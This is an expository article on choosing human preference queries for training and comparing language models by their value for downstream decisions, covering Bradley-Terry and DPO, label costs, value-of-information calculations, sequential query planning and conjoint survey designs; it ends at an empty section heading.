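# Choosing preference questions by the decisions they can change

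## Preference data and the decisions that rest on it

Preference data are records of which output of an AI system a person liked better. Companies that build chatbots pay people, usually called annotators, to produce these records in large numbers, because nobody has a formula for a good reply but most people can choose between two. Developers use these choices to train language models (systems that produce text in answer to text), to compare finished models, and occasionally to rewrite the rules a model should follow.

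A preference query is any question that asks a person to compare, rate or rank model outputs. Developers can write far more of these queries than they can afford to ask, so someone has to choose which ones to use.

### From two replies to a trained model

Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the panic normal and suggests a single practice run followed by rest. If an annotator picks the warmer reply, that shows only that this person judged it better than the blunt one for this prompt, not that it is correct. Lambert points out that both replies in a pair can be wrong and the comparison can still be useful for training.

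The developer stores a short record of each comparison. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write it as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two replies, and Z is 1 if the annotator preferred the first reply and 0 otherwise. Some annotation screens collect more detail. A five-point scale allows a tie at its midpoint. The eight-point scale in some of Anthropic's early work had no midpoint, and Anthropic still reduced the answers to a binary signal for training. A forced choice is a comparison in which the annotator must pick one of two outputs and cannot declare a tie or decline to answer. Most of the standard mathematics assumes forced choices.

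The next step is a reward model, typically a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, r(x, y). The usual bridge from these numbers to labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the logistic function. If the warm reply scores 2.0 and the blunt one 1.2, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted chance that an annotator picks the warm reply is about 0.69. Scores of 12.0 and 11.2 would give the same probability, since only the gap matters. Training shifts the gap in favour of the reply the annotator chose, and shifts it more when that choice was less expected. The strength of the shift is 0.69 after a vote for the blunt reply and 0.31 after a vote for the warm one. Liu and colleagues read the probability as the preference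 of a whole population from which annotators are drawn at random. It could equally describe one person whose choice varies, and a single forced choice cannot distinguish between the two cases.

Two training methods use such labels to change a model's policy, meaning how it responds to inputs. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer starts with a model that already follows instructions and trains a reward model on the labels. The policy then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. Because the scores only approximate what people want, the developer also limits how far the policy may drift from the starting model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts this limit as part of the method.

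Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, does without the separate reward model. It works on the policy's own probabilities for the two replies. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, write out the quantity that training minimises, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(βΔ), with Δ = log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

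The chosen reply is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. The policy in training is π, π_ref is a frozen copy of its starting point, and β is a constant that controls how far π can move from π_ref. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Δ is the log-ratio for y_w minus the log-ratio for y_l. At the start the two policies are identical, so Δ is zero and the implied probability that the annotator prefers y_w is one half. If training doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l, Δ rises to about 1.39, but with β at 0.1 the implied probability is only 0.53.

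### What developers decide with the answers

A downstream decision is a choice the developer will make using the data. The most common is which reply to reinforce, as just described. No one at the company acts on a single label. Thousands of labels, each with a small effect, together produce a policy, so it is hard to tell afterwards what any one answer did.

Choosing which candidate policy to deploy is a much more visible decision. Lambert notes that some products show users two replies side by side, and that the developer may use their picks only to compare models, without training on them. A language model can also judge replies in place of users. Banerjee and colleagues rate each model by its win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which such a judge prefers the model's reply to a reference reply. If one candidate wins 62% of the time and another 55%, further labels that lower the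 first figure to 60% don't change the choice.

Developers also have to decide whether a model should treat all users alike. When annotators disagree, a developer can average out the disagreement (denoise), let the model behave differently for different people (personalise), or have it seek clarification (ask). OpenAI does some of each. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets defaults for all users but marks many of them as guidelines, which a user's context can override. Personalisation may not override anything above guideline level.

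Asking a clarifying question also takes the user's time and patience. The October 2025 Model Spec has a rule for instructions that a model finds in, say, a file it has opened. If the user might have intended the instruction but following it could have serious side effects, the model should ask. If the instruction is clearly intended and low-risk, the model should follow it, and in most remaining cases it should make its best guess and flag the assumption. The Spec also bars the model from asking users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse them. Preference data can inform such rules only if someone has asked people about the model's questions as well as its replies.

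### A rule that changed

Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the whole process, and outsiders can seldom trace a changed rule back to the answers behind it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is an exception. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and gave each person 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different things from a model. Participants ranked four candidate replies to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the existing Model Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

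Participants' rankings matched the document about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and tested whether they improved the match with participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand, which caught some things the automated method missed, such as how the model should treat indirect signs of suicidal intent. Internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, deferring others and setting the rest aside.

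LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the adopted change as a clarification that models may write political content on any topic if it is "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience". That wording is in the October 2025 Model Spec. Participants also gave substantial support to politically tailored content and to erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI kept its restriction on tailored political content and put off allowing erotica.

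So collected preferences can change a rule, though the change here was modest. OpenAI did not take the final wording back to the participants, and it says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. It also did not adopt some proposals. On tailored persuasion, the reviewers worried about manipulation on a mass scale, which participants could not assess by ranking four replies to one prompt at a time. Another thousand rankings of the same prompts would probably have left the restriction unchanged.

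### What a label costs

Estimates of the price of a human label range from ten cents to more than ten dollars, depending on the task and the source. Lambert puts it at a dollar or more per prompt as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per sample for labour alone, based on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which curated training pairs for reward models, reports 10 to 70 cents per pair. The project used fewer than 20 annotators over about nine months. They spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and completed 2,000 to 3,000 a week.

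Labels from a language model cost far less than human labels. Banerjee and colleagues generated synthetic pairs, including both the conversation and the label, for one to two cents each. At those prices, $1,000 buys either 769 human pairs or, for their helpfulness task, about 98,000 synthetic ones. Human data never won on that task at matched budgets. It overtook the best synthetic result only at a budget of $13,000, and only for two of the three models tested. On summarisation it never did. These win rates come from a machine judge, which the researchers checked against two people on only 50 comparisons per task, so they may somewhat overstate the value of synthetic data. Even so, anyone who buys human labels now has to explain what those labels provide that a model's could not. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise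 and high bias. He also reports that leading companies still regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

Collecting preference data takes time as well as money. Developers have to book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. In Lambert's account, a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, might deliver weekly batches for six weeks, with more waste in the early batches. The model changes in the meantime. Labels are most useful when the replies come from the current family of models, so data that a team cannot promptly use in training tend to become outdated.

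Tired annotators also give worse answers. Liu and colleagues model this by assuming that an annotator either reads a pair carefully or flips a coin. For the presentation example, an annotator who is careful four times in five would pick the warm reply with probability 0.65 instead of 0.69. The distortion on one pair is small, but the coin flips cost as much money as the careful answers. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that put label noise above 20% in many datasets. Noise can also change a decision. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data and found that the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

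### Beliefs, payoffs and answers that matter

To decide whether a label is worth its price, a developer needs three ideas from decision theory. A prior is the set of probabilities the developer assigns to the possibilities before seeing an answer. A posterior is the same set after the answer, revised according to how likely that answer was under each possibility. The expected payoff of an action is its average payoff across the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.

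Suppose a developer must deploy either a brief policy or a detailed one, and thinks there is a 70% chance that most users prefer the brief one. Deploying the policy that most users prefer is worth 10 points, the other nothing. The expected payoffs are 7 for brief and 3 for detailed, so brief it is. Now the developer can pay annotators to compare the two, and assumes that each, independently, sides with the majority of users 60% of the time. The first annotator prefers detailed. The posterior for brief becomes

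(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

and the developer still deploys the brief policy. A second vote for detailed brings the figure down to 0.51, which is still enough. Only a third in a row, at 0.41, reverses the choice. Every one of these answers taught the developer something, yet a budget for one or two labels would have been money thrown away, because no answer they could have brought would have changed the deployment. With a prior of 55% instead of 70%, the very first contrary vote would have reversed it.

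The same procedure works for real reward models, which have many more unknowns than this example. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) approximates a posterior over the roughly 512 parameters in the last layer of a reward model, which gives each reply a score with a margin of uncertainty. It uses that uncertainty to choose which replies to compare next.

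Much of the research on choosing queries aims at an accurate reward model. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the problem as choosing which comparisons to ask about, and which annotators to ask, to learn the most about the reward model on a limited budget. A developer with a decision to make has a narrower interest in how much an answer would improve that decision. Decision theorists call the expected improvement from seeing an answer before deciding the value of information. A reward model can keep improving long after the improvements stop affecting the choice between two policies, so before paying for a label, the developer needs to know which answers would change the decision.

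## Calculating what an answer is worth before asking

Before asking a question, a developer can't know how an annotator will answer, but can easily list the possible answers. For each one, the developer can work out the posterior and find the action with the highest expected payoff under it. The average of these payoffs, weighted by how likely each answer is, is the expected payoff of asking first. Subtracting the expected payoff of deciding now gives the value of the question.

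Raiffa and Schlaifer set out this calculation for business decisions in their textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They called it preposterior analysis because the analyst works with possible posteriors before collecting the data.

### Perfect, partial and sample information

Write d for a decision, θ for everything unknown that bears on the payoff, and U(d, θ) for the payoff itself. A developer who decides now can expect at most max_d E[U(d, θ)]. The expected value of perfect information is the gain from learning θ exactly before choosing:

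EVPI = E[max_d U(d, θ)] − max_d E[U(d, θ)]

The two terms differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. With perfect information, the developer picks the best decision for each possible θ, but without it, they must pick one decision for all of them. No amount of data can be worth more than the EVPI, so if the EVPI is less than the cost of the cheapest study, no study is worth running.

A study may settle only one of several unknowns. Call that parameter φ and everything else ψ. The expected value of partial perfect information is the gain from learning φ exactly while ψ stays uncertain:

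EVPPI(φ) = E_φ[max_d E[U(d, φ, ψ) | φ]] − max_d E[U(d, θ)]

Real answers are noisy and reveal no parameter exactly. For data X, such as one label or a batch of fifty, the expected value of sample information is

EVSI(X) = E_X[max_d E[U(d, θ) | X]] − max_d E[U(d, θ)]

None of these quantities can be negative, since the developer can ignore the data, but the net value, which is the EVSI minus the cost of collecting X, can be. To calculate it, the developer has to express payoffs and label prices in the same unit, which is often the hardest part.

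In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, calculated how much it is worth to learn an unknown before making a decision. In his example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Learning the cost before bidding would raise expected profit by 0.010, learning the rival bid by 0.281, and learning both by 0.302, which is slightly more than the sum of the first two. An analyst therefore can't value the unknowns separately and add up the results.

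Health economists began using the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) in the 1990s. A model that compares two treatments may have dozens of uncertain inputs, such as survival rates, side effects and hospital costs, and a funder wants to know which of them deserves a new trial. Felli and Hazen proposed in 1998 that analysts judge an input by its EVPPI. Analysts usually looked instead at how much the model's results changed when the input changed, but an input can change the results a lot without changing which treatment is best. Calculating EVPPI generally takes two nested loops of simulation. The outer loop draws a value for the input, and the inner loop averages over the other inputs to find the best treatment given that value. Multiplying the EVPPI per patient by the number of patients affected gives an upper limit on what the trial could be worth. A developer can multiply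 by the number of users instead.

### Keep A or switch to B

Suppose a developer runs policy A and is considering switching to policy B. Switching gains 100 points if 70% of people prefer B and loses 100 points if only 30% do. Keeping A has a value of 0 either way. For simplicity, the developer assumes these are the only two possibilities and gives the 70% case a probability of 0.4.

Switching now has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so the developer would keep A and get 0. With perfect information, the developer would switch in the good case and keep A in the bad one, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference, 40 − 0 = 40.

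Now take a single label from a randomly chosen annotator:

P(vote for B) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46

P(good case | vote for B) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 0.61

Expected payoff of switching after that vote = 100 × (0.28 − 0.18) / 0.46 ≈ 21.7

EVSI = 0.46 × 21.7 + 0.54 × 0 = 10

After a vote for A, the posterior falls to 0.22 and the developer keeps A, so the last line contains a zero. One label provides a quarter of the value of perfect information. If each point is worth $1,000, the label is worth $10,000 and costs perhaps $1 to $10.

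In this example, the value of one label is 100 × (prior − 0.3) for priors between 0.3 and 0.5. It peaks at 20 when the prior is 0.5 and falls back to zero at 0.7. One more label has no value to a developer who is already at least 70% sure in either direction.

Careless answers reduce a label's value more than proportionally. If one answer in five is a coin flip, the chance of a vote for B is 0.66 in the good case and 0.34 in the bad one. At a prior of 0.4, the label is then worth 100 × (0.4 × 0.66 − 0.6 × 0.34) = 6, which is 40% less than it would be without the coin flips. If half the answers are coin flips, the label is worth nothing.

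Preferences are seldom the only unknown. Suppose B's running costs are equally likely to be 30 points higher or 30 points lower than budgeted. Learning only the costs is worth 5 points, because half the time they turn out lower, which raises the expected payoff of switching from −20 to +10. Learning only the preferences is still worth 40. Learning both is also worth 40, because once the developer knows what people prefer, a 30-point change in costs can't reverse the choice. The two separate values add up to 45, more than the value of learning both, whereas in Howard's bidding case they add up to less. If costs could differ from the budget by only 15 points either way, learning them would be worth nothing even on its own.

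### Labels that are worth something only together

If the prior drops to 0.2, switching now has an expected payoff of −60, and the EVPI is 20. The chance of a vote for B is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, and after such a vote the posterior is 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37. Switching would still lose 26 points on average. The developer keeps A whatever the annotator says, so the label is worth 0, even though it has positive information gain (the expected reduction in uncertainty).

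With two labels, the developer switches only if both favour B. The probability that both favour B and the good case holds is 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098, and the probability that both favour B and the bad case holds is 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072. Switching gains 100 points in the good case and loses 100 in the bad one, so the two labels are worth 100 × (0.098 − 0.072) = 2.6 points. With three labels, the developer switches only if all three favour B, because a two-to-one vote for B would bring the posterior probability of the good case back to only 0.37. Three labels are therefore worth 100 × (0.2 × 0.7³ − 0.8 × 0.3³) = 4.7 points. The table gives the values for larger numbers of labels.

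| Labels in the batch | Votes for B needed to switch | Value | Value per label | Net value at 1 point per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no vote is enough | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.30 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.7 | 1.57 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.3 | 1.58 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 8.1 | 1.62 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 9.2 | 1.54 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 5 | 10.6 | 1.52 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 11.5 | 1.44 | 3.5 |

At 1 point per label, the best batch size is seven labels, but at 2 points no batch is worth buying. When the price falls below 1.62 points, the developer goes from buying nothing to buying five labels. A single label is not worth buying at any positive price.

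Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that this pattern is common. Suppose a signal's informativeness can be increased gradually from zero. If the signal's probabilities and the best action both change smoothly near zero, the first small increase has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extend the theorem and explain why it holds. Near zero, the decision-maker takes practically the same action after every signal. Making the signal slightly more informative shifts probability from some signals to others, but the shifts cancel out because all the signals lead to the same action. If more informative signals are useful, the value of information has to rise at an increasing rate somewhere. Economists call this a nonconcavity, and it means the usual assumption of diminishing returns fails at the start.

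One exception is someone who is exactly indifferent between two actions, because even the smallest hint helps them choose. In the A/B example, a developer with a prior of 0.5 would gain from any annotator more accurate than a coin flip. Another exception is a signal that occasionally reveals the truth outright, which can also have value from the start. Chade and Schlee prove that no rescaling of the unit of information removes the problem, as long as the first bit of information has a positive marginal cost. They also give an example in which the value keeps accelerating as the sample grows, so the problem can continue past the first few observations.

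Whether the value of information is concave can depend on how the amount of information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure makes the value concave everywhere, while another, adversarial measure almost never does. A developer who pays by the label has little use for this choice of measure, since the label is already the unit being bought.

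Expecting free information later can also make a weak signal worth having now, as *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) argues. In the A/B example, a vote today is worth 2.6 points to a developer with a prior of 0.2 who will get one free vote next week, though neither vote is worth anything alone.

Because of the nonconcavity, a developer with several candidates can do better by concentrating labels on one rival than by spreading them evenly. Suppose A has two rivals, B and C, each with a prior of 0.2, and there is money for two labels. One label on each rival is worth nothing, but two labels on B are worth 2.6, even though the developer has no reason to favour B over C. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, analyse this effect for the general problem of picking the best of many alternatives. When many of the alternatives look identical,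 it is often better to ignore some than to spread the budget evenly. They also prove that the value becomes concave once every alternative has had enough measurements, so the effect mainly matters for small budgets.

Their remedy is to calculate the average value per measurement for each possible number of repeated measurements, then score the alternative by the highest average. In the table, that highest average is 1.62, at five labels. The rule would therefore direct attention to B, which a rule that considered only one label would miss. The score can mislead if the budget runs out before the fifth label.

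### Looking one answer ahead

The simplest way to choose queries in sequence is to value each one as if the decision came right after its answer. This is one-step lookahead, and operations researchers call it the knowledge gradient. For a query q with possible answers r and cost c(q), the score is

score(q) = {Σ_r P(r | q) max_d E[U(d, θ) | r] − max_d E[U(d, θ)]} / c(q)

The numerator is the EVSI of a single answer. The developer asks the query with the highest score, updates the posterior and recomputes all the scores.

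Powell, who helped develop the method, traces it to a 2008 paper by Frazier, Powell and Dayanik in his annotated bibliography, *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*. The method is by design the best rule when one measurement remains. In that paper's setting, where beliefs about the alternatives follow normal distributions, it also eventually finds the best alternative if the measurements never run out. In experiments it did as well as other standard rules, and often better.

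Those results rely on measurements that can take any value, so a single extreme reading could overturn any ranking, and every measurement has at least a tiny chance of changing the decision. A forced choice has only two possible answers, and each can move the posterior only by a limited amount. If no answer to any query could displace the leading candidate, every query scores zero and the method cannot choose between them, however uncertain the developer still is. In the A/B example with a prior of 0.2, one-step lookahead would recommend keeping A without asking anyone.

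*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example in which this failure greatly reduces the user's utility. A system must choose among seven decisions on behalf of a user. Six outcomes form a ring. Two neighbouring outcomes have utility between 0.9 and 1 for the user, and the other four have utility between 0 and 0.1, but the system has no information about which pair the user prefers. Six of the decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. The seventh gives a safe outcome with utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

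At the start, each risky decision has an expected utility of 0.35 and the safe one has 0.75. If the system asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it, two possible pairs remain, and the best risky decision has an expected utility of 0.725, still below the safe one's 0.75. After a negative answer, the gap is larger. Neither answer changes the best decision, so every question has a value of zero and one-step lookahead chooses the safe decision immediately. Yet two or three well-chosen questions, if the user answers correctly, would identify the pair and raise expected utility to 0.95, and Boutilier deducted only 0.02 per question.

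### Planning the whole sequence

The full solution is to value a query by everything it makes possible later, including further queries. In the A/B example this is short enough to do by hand. Keep the prior at 0.2, set the price at 2 points per label, where no batch was worth buying, and let the developer buy up to three labels one at a time. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

- After two votes for B, switching at once has an expected payoff of 15.3. A third label raises this to 27.6, because a contrary vote would send the developer back to A. After paying for the label that leaves 25.6, so it is worth buying.
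- After one vote for B, the next annotator also votes for B with probability 0.45. Otherwise the developer is back at the prior with one label left, and stops. Asking is worth 0.45 × 25.6 − 2 ≈ 9.5, while stopping is worth 0.
- At the start, the first vote goes to B with probability 0.38, so asking is worth 0.38 × 9.5 − 2 ≈ 1.6.

The sequential plan gains more points than it uses, even though its first question has no value on its own. A batch of three labels would have used 6 points for a benefit of 4.7. The sequential plan has the same benefit but stops at the first vote for A, so it uses only 1.55 labels on average, or 3.1 points.

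Boutilier wrote the general version as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting when the true state is hidden. The hidden state here is the user's utility function, which never changes. At each step the system either asks a question or makes a final decision. If P stands for its current beliefs and P_r for its beliefs after answer r, the best achievable value satisfies

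V(P) = max{ max_d EU(d, P), max_q [Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r) − c(q)] }

where EU(d, P) is the expected utility of decision d under those beliefs. (Boutilier also discounts future steps, which the equation leaves out.) Since V appears on both sides, the value of asking now depends on the value of every situation that might follow. One-step lookahead amounts to replacing V(P_r) on the right with the payoff of deciding immediately.

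The equation is very hard to solve because beliefs about utilities are distributions over a continuous space, so the system can't list them all. In Boutilier's representation, each answer can double the number of pieces needed to describe the beliefs, up to 2ᵗ pieces after t answers. He therefore approximated the value of each type of question with a quadratic function trained in advance. The main stage of training took about 3.3 hours for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions and, at the speeds he reports, about 38 hours for one with twenty outcomes and thirty decisions. On the ring example, the approach did account for the value of asking a sequence of questions, but it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, which Boutilier attributed to the loose approximation.

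Computers are far faster now, but the number of sequences grows even faster. A developer choosing among 40 candidate policies has 780 pairs to compare. If the developer can also ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each candidate, there are 820 possible queries, each with two answers. Looking three queries ahead means more than four billion branches.

### Asking about the candidates near the cutoff

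Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, found a way to prepare for later queries without enumerating them. A decision-maker must pick the best k items from a pool without knowing each item's utility. The items could be language models, job applicants or product ideas. Evaluators can give one item a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or make a forced choice between two. The aim is to minimise expected opportunity cost, meaning the total utility of the true best k minus the total utility of the k selected, so the penalty for a mistake depends on how much utility is lost.

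Their method starts by estimating a cutoff, the utility level q that k items exceed on average under current beliefs. If the belief about item i is normal with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the simplest version of the cutoff solves Σᵢ Φ((μᵢ − q)/σᵢ) = k, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method then adds up the expected size of the mistakes around it:

L = Σ_selected E[max(q − θᵢ, 0)] + Σ_rejected E[max(θᵢ − q, 0)]

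Here θᵢ is the true utility of item i, and the "selected" items are the k items with the highest current means. A selected item adds to L the amount by which it may fall short of the cutoff, and a rejected item adds the amount by which it may exceed the cutoff. Goldberger and Rudi prove that L is never smaller than the expected opportunity cost, so reducing L also limits the loss the decision-maker cares about. Each round, the method picks the rating or comparison that should reduce L most per unit of cost.

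In this calculation, an answer changes only the uncertainty about the items, not their means. A query can therefore score well even when no single answer to it would change the selection. For example, if two rejected items are 0.2 and 2 below the cutoff, each with a standard deviation of 1, reducing the standard deviation to 0.8 cuts L by 0.078 for the nearer item and 0.007 for the farther one. The method therefore keeps asking about the nearer item when one-step lookahead may assign no value to doing so.

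The researchers admit that their first method for mixing ratings with comparisons would ask for too many ratings. A rating gives some information about how good the items are on average, while a comparison gives none. Knowing the average doesn't help anyone choose the best k items, because raising every utility by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. But the first method used a fixed cutoff, which made L fall when the average became clearer. In the final version, the cutoff moves with the utilities, mostly those of items close to it, so L no longer falls just because the average is clearer.

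Preparing for later queries makes no sense when few or none remain, so the method switches to one-step lookahead near the end of the budget. To choose the switching point, the decision-maker simulates the whole process before starting, first with no switch and then with progressively earlier switches until the simulated loss stops falling. In Goldberger and Rudi's example, with 40 items and two to select, this search put the switch at 95% of the budget. Switching at 80% was better by less than 1%.

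They tested the method in 24 simulated set-ups with 10 to 160 items, running each 1,000 times. Each rating used 1 unit of the budget and was right 75% of the time. Each comparison used 2 or 3 units and agreed with the true order 85% of the time for two randomly chosen items. The budget was four units per item, so with 40 items it allowed 160 ratings or 53 three-unit comparisons. The table shows how simpler approaches did.

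| Approach | Final expected opportunity cost, relative to the full method |
|---|---|
| One-step lookahead, using the cutoff rule whenever it gets stuck | Higher in 23 of 24 set-ups, by over 30% in 16 of them and by up to 281% |
| Ratings only | 1.34 to 15.9 times as high |
| Ratings for the first half of the budget, then comparisons | Higher in 22 of 24 set-ups, by up to 29% |
| An earlier rule based on one-step information gain about the best k (up to 40 items) | 1.7 to 12 times as high |

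The one-step lookahead version never has to choose at random, but it still loses to the full method, so getting stuck is only part of its problem. It also spends its early budget on answers that might improve the selection immediately, and learns less that is useful later. It leads for much of the first half of the budget, and the full method overtakes it around the middle. When the whole budget was only one unit per item, one-step lookahead did as well or better, so a developer who can collect only a few labels has little reason to use anything more complex.

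When the method is free to choose the type of question, it spends the first half of the budget mostly on ratings, at first spread almost evenly over the items and then increasingly on the better ones. It gradually shifts to comparisons, which it concentrates on items near the cutoff. How much the mixture helps depends on how much of the budget each type of question uses. When a comparison used 2 units, comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture. When it used 3, the loss grew by 57% to 167% for comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% for the mixture. In some set-ups, the fixed schedule in the table, with ratings first and comparisons after, came close enough that a team without the software could reasonably start with it.

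All of these evaluators were simulated, and they followed nearly the same model that the method assumes. Goldberger and Rudi also tested the method with its assumptions violated. They ran 18 tests with evaluators who varied in accuracy or strictness, or whose accuracy the method had misjudged. In 16 of them, the final loss changed by between −9% and +27%. In the other two, it rose by 41% and 74%. Both times the evaluators were much more accurate than the method assumed, so it gave too much weight to a few early thumbs-ups and started comparing the apparent leaders before getting ratings for enough of the others.

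None of these tests gave an item different values for different people. The model assigns each item one utility and treats all other variation as noise. If half the users want brief answers and half want detailed ones, the method will treat their disagreement as error and average it out. The simulations also have no counterpart to choosing prompts, which is part of comparing language models, and a candidate that wins on coding questions may lose on medical ones.

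Developers also can rarely choose labels one at a time. Goldberger and Rudi adapted the method to batches by choosing the queries in a batch one after another and allowing for what the earlier ones should reveal, to avoid using several queries to resolve the same uncertainty. The final loss was 5% to 8% higher than with single queries when there were 32 rounds, and 31% to 145% higher when there were four. A contract that delivers six weekly batches, like the one Lambert describes, is much closer to the four-round case. Even so, with 80 or 160 items the four-round version beat one-step lookahead that chose every query individually.

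## Survey designs that measure what the decision needs

A team that collects labels in a few large batches has to choose most of its questions before it sees many answers. Market researchers have had the same problem for decades, because they usually write a whole questionnaire before anyone fills it in. Their standard tool is conjoint analysis, which describes products by their attributes and estimates how much each attribute matters from people's judgements of whole products.

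*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) shows a typical screen from a survey about redesigning Polaroid's I-Zone camera. Respondents saw several cameras that differed in price, picture quality, styling covers and other features, and clicked on the one they would buy. The analyst infers how much respondents value a styling cover from many such choices, so they don't have to state its value themselves.

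Let x_A and x_B list the attributes of two options, and let β hold the weight a person gives to each attribute (marketers call these weights partworths). Then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(βᵀz), with z = x_A − x_B

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum as the reward. The same survey measures preferences between chatbot replies if the attributes are length, warmth and number of caveats instead of price and picture quality. Many reward models end in the same kind of weighted sum, but a neural network computes the attributes, which often number in the thousands and have no names.

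### What a question reveals about the weights

Statisticians summarise how much a set of questions can reveal about the weights in the Fisher information matrix. For forced choices it is

I = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the probability that the respondent picks the first option in question i. The product zᵢzᵢᵀ records what the question is about, so a pair of replies that differ only in warmth contributes information about warmth and nothing else. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 when the choice is a toss-up and 0.09 when 90% of people would choose the same way. With enough answers, the inverse matrix I⁻¹ approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the estimated weights.

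A D-optimal design is the set of questions that maximises the determinant of I, which makes the joint confidence region for all the weights as small as possible. An A-optimal design minimises the trace tr(I⁻¹), the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which are the variances of the individual weights. Toubia and Hauser (2007) point out in *On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs* that both have a Bayesian justification. With no prior information, the D-optimal design maximises expected information gain and the A-optimal design minimises expected squared error.

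Neither criterion refers to a decision. To bring one in, write δ for the error in the estimated weights and suppose that the error costs the developer about δᵀHδ. The matrix H records how much an error in each direction hurts the decision, with zeros where an error does no harm. The expected cost is then

E[δᵀHδ] = tr(H E[δδᵀ]) ≈ tr(H I⁻¹)

A decision-weighted design minimises this quantity. If every weight matters equally and separately, H is the identity matrix and the result is the A-optimal design. If the decision uses only one combination of weights, cᵀβ, then H = ccᵀ and the criterion is the variance of that combination.

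### Sixty questions, split two ways

Suppose a developer is considering a policy that would make replies one unit more detailed and 0.2 units warmer. Whether users would like the change depends on w₁ + 0.2w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on detail and warmth. Each question measures one weight with a noise variance of 1, and the budget covers sixty questions.

| Questions on detail / warmth | Variance of w₁ + 0.2w₂ | Sum of the two variances (A) | Determinant of I (D) |
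|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 | 1/30 + 0.04/30 = 0.0347 | 0.067 | 900 |
| 50 / 10 | 1/50 + 0.04/10 = 0.0240 | 0.120 | 500 |

The even split is better on both standard criteria but worse for the decision, because it would need about 87 questions, 44% more, to estimate the combination as precisely as the 50/10 split does with sixty. When all questions are equally noisy and each measures one weight, the best split is proportional to the coefficients in the decision. Here they are 1 and 0.2, so the best split is five to one.

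The extra precision may not change the choice, though. If the true value of w₁ + 0.2w₂ is 1, the estimated sign will almost always be right with either split. If it is 0.2, the sign will be wrong about 14% of the time with the even split and about 10% with the 50/10 split. The trace criterion gives the same result in both cases because it measures the size of errors, not how close the decision is. It is a simpler substitute for the value-of-information calculation, and works best when the choice is close or when the developer is setting something adjustable, such as a target length, where the loss grows steadily with the size of the error.

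### Managerial efficiency

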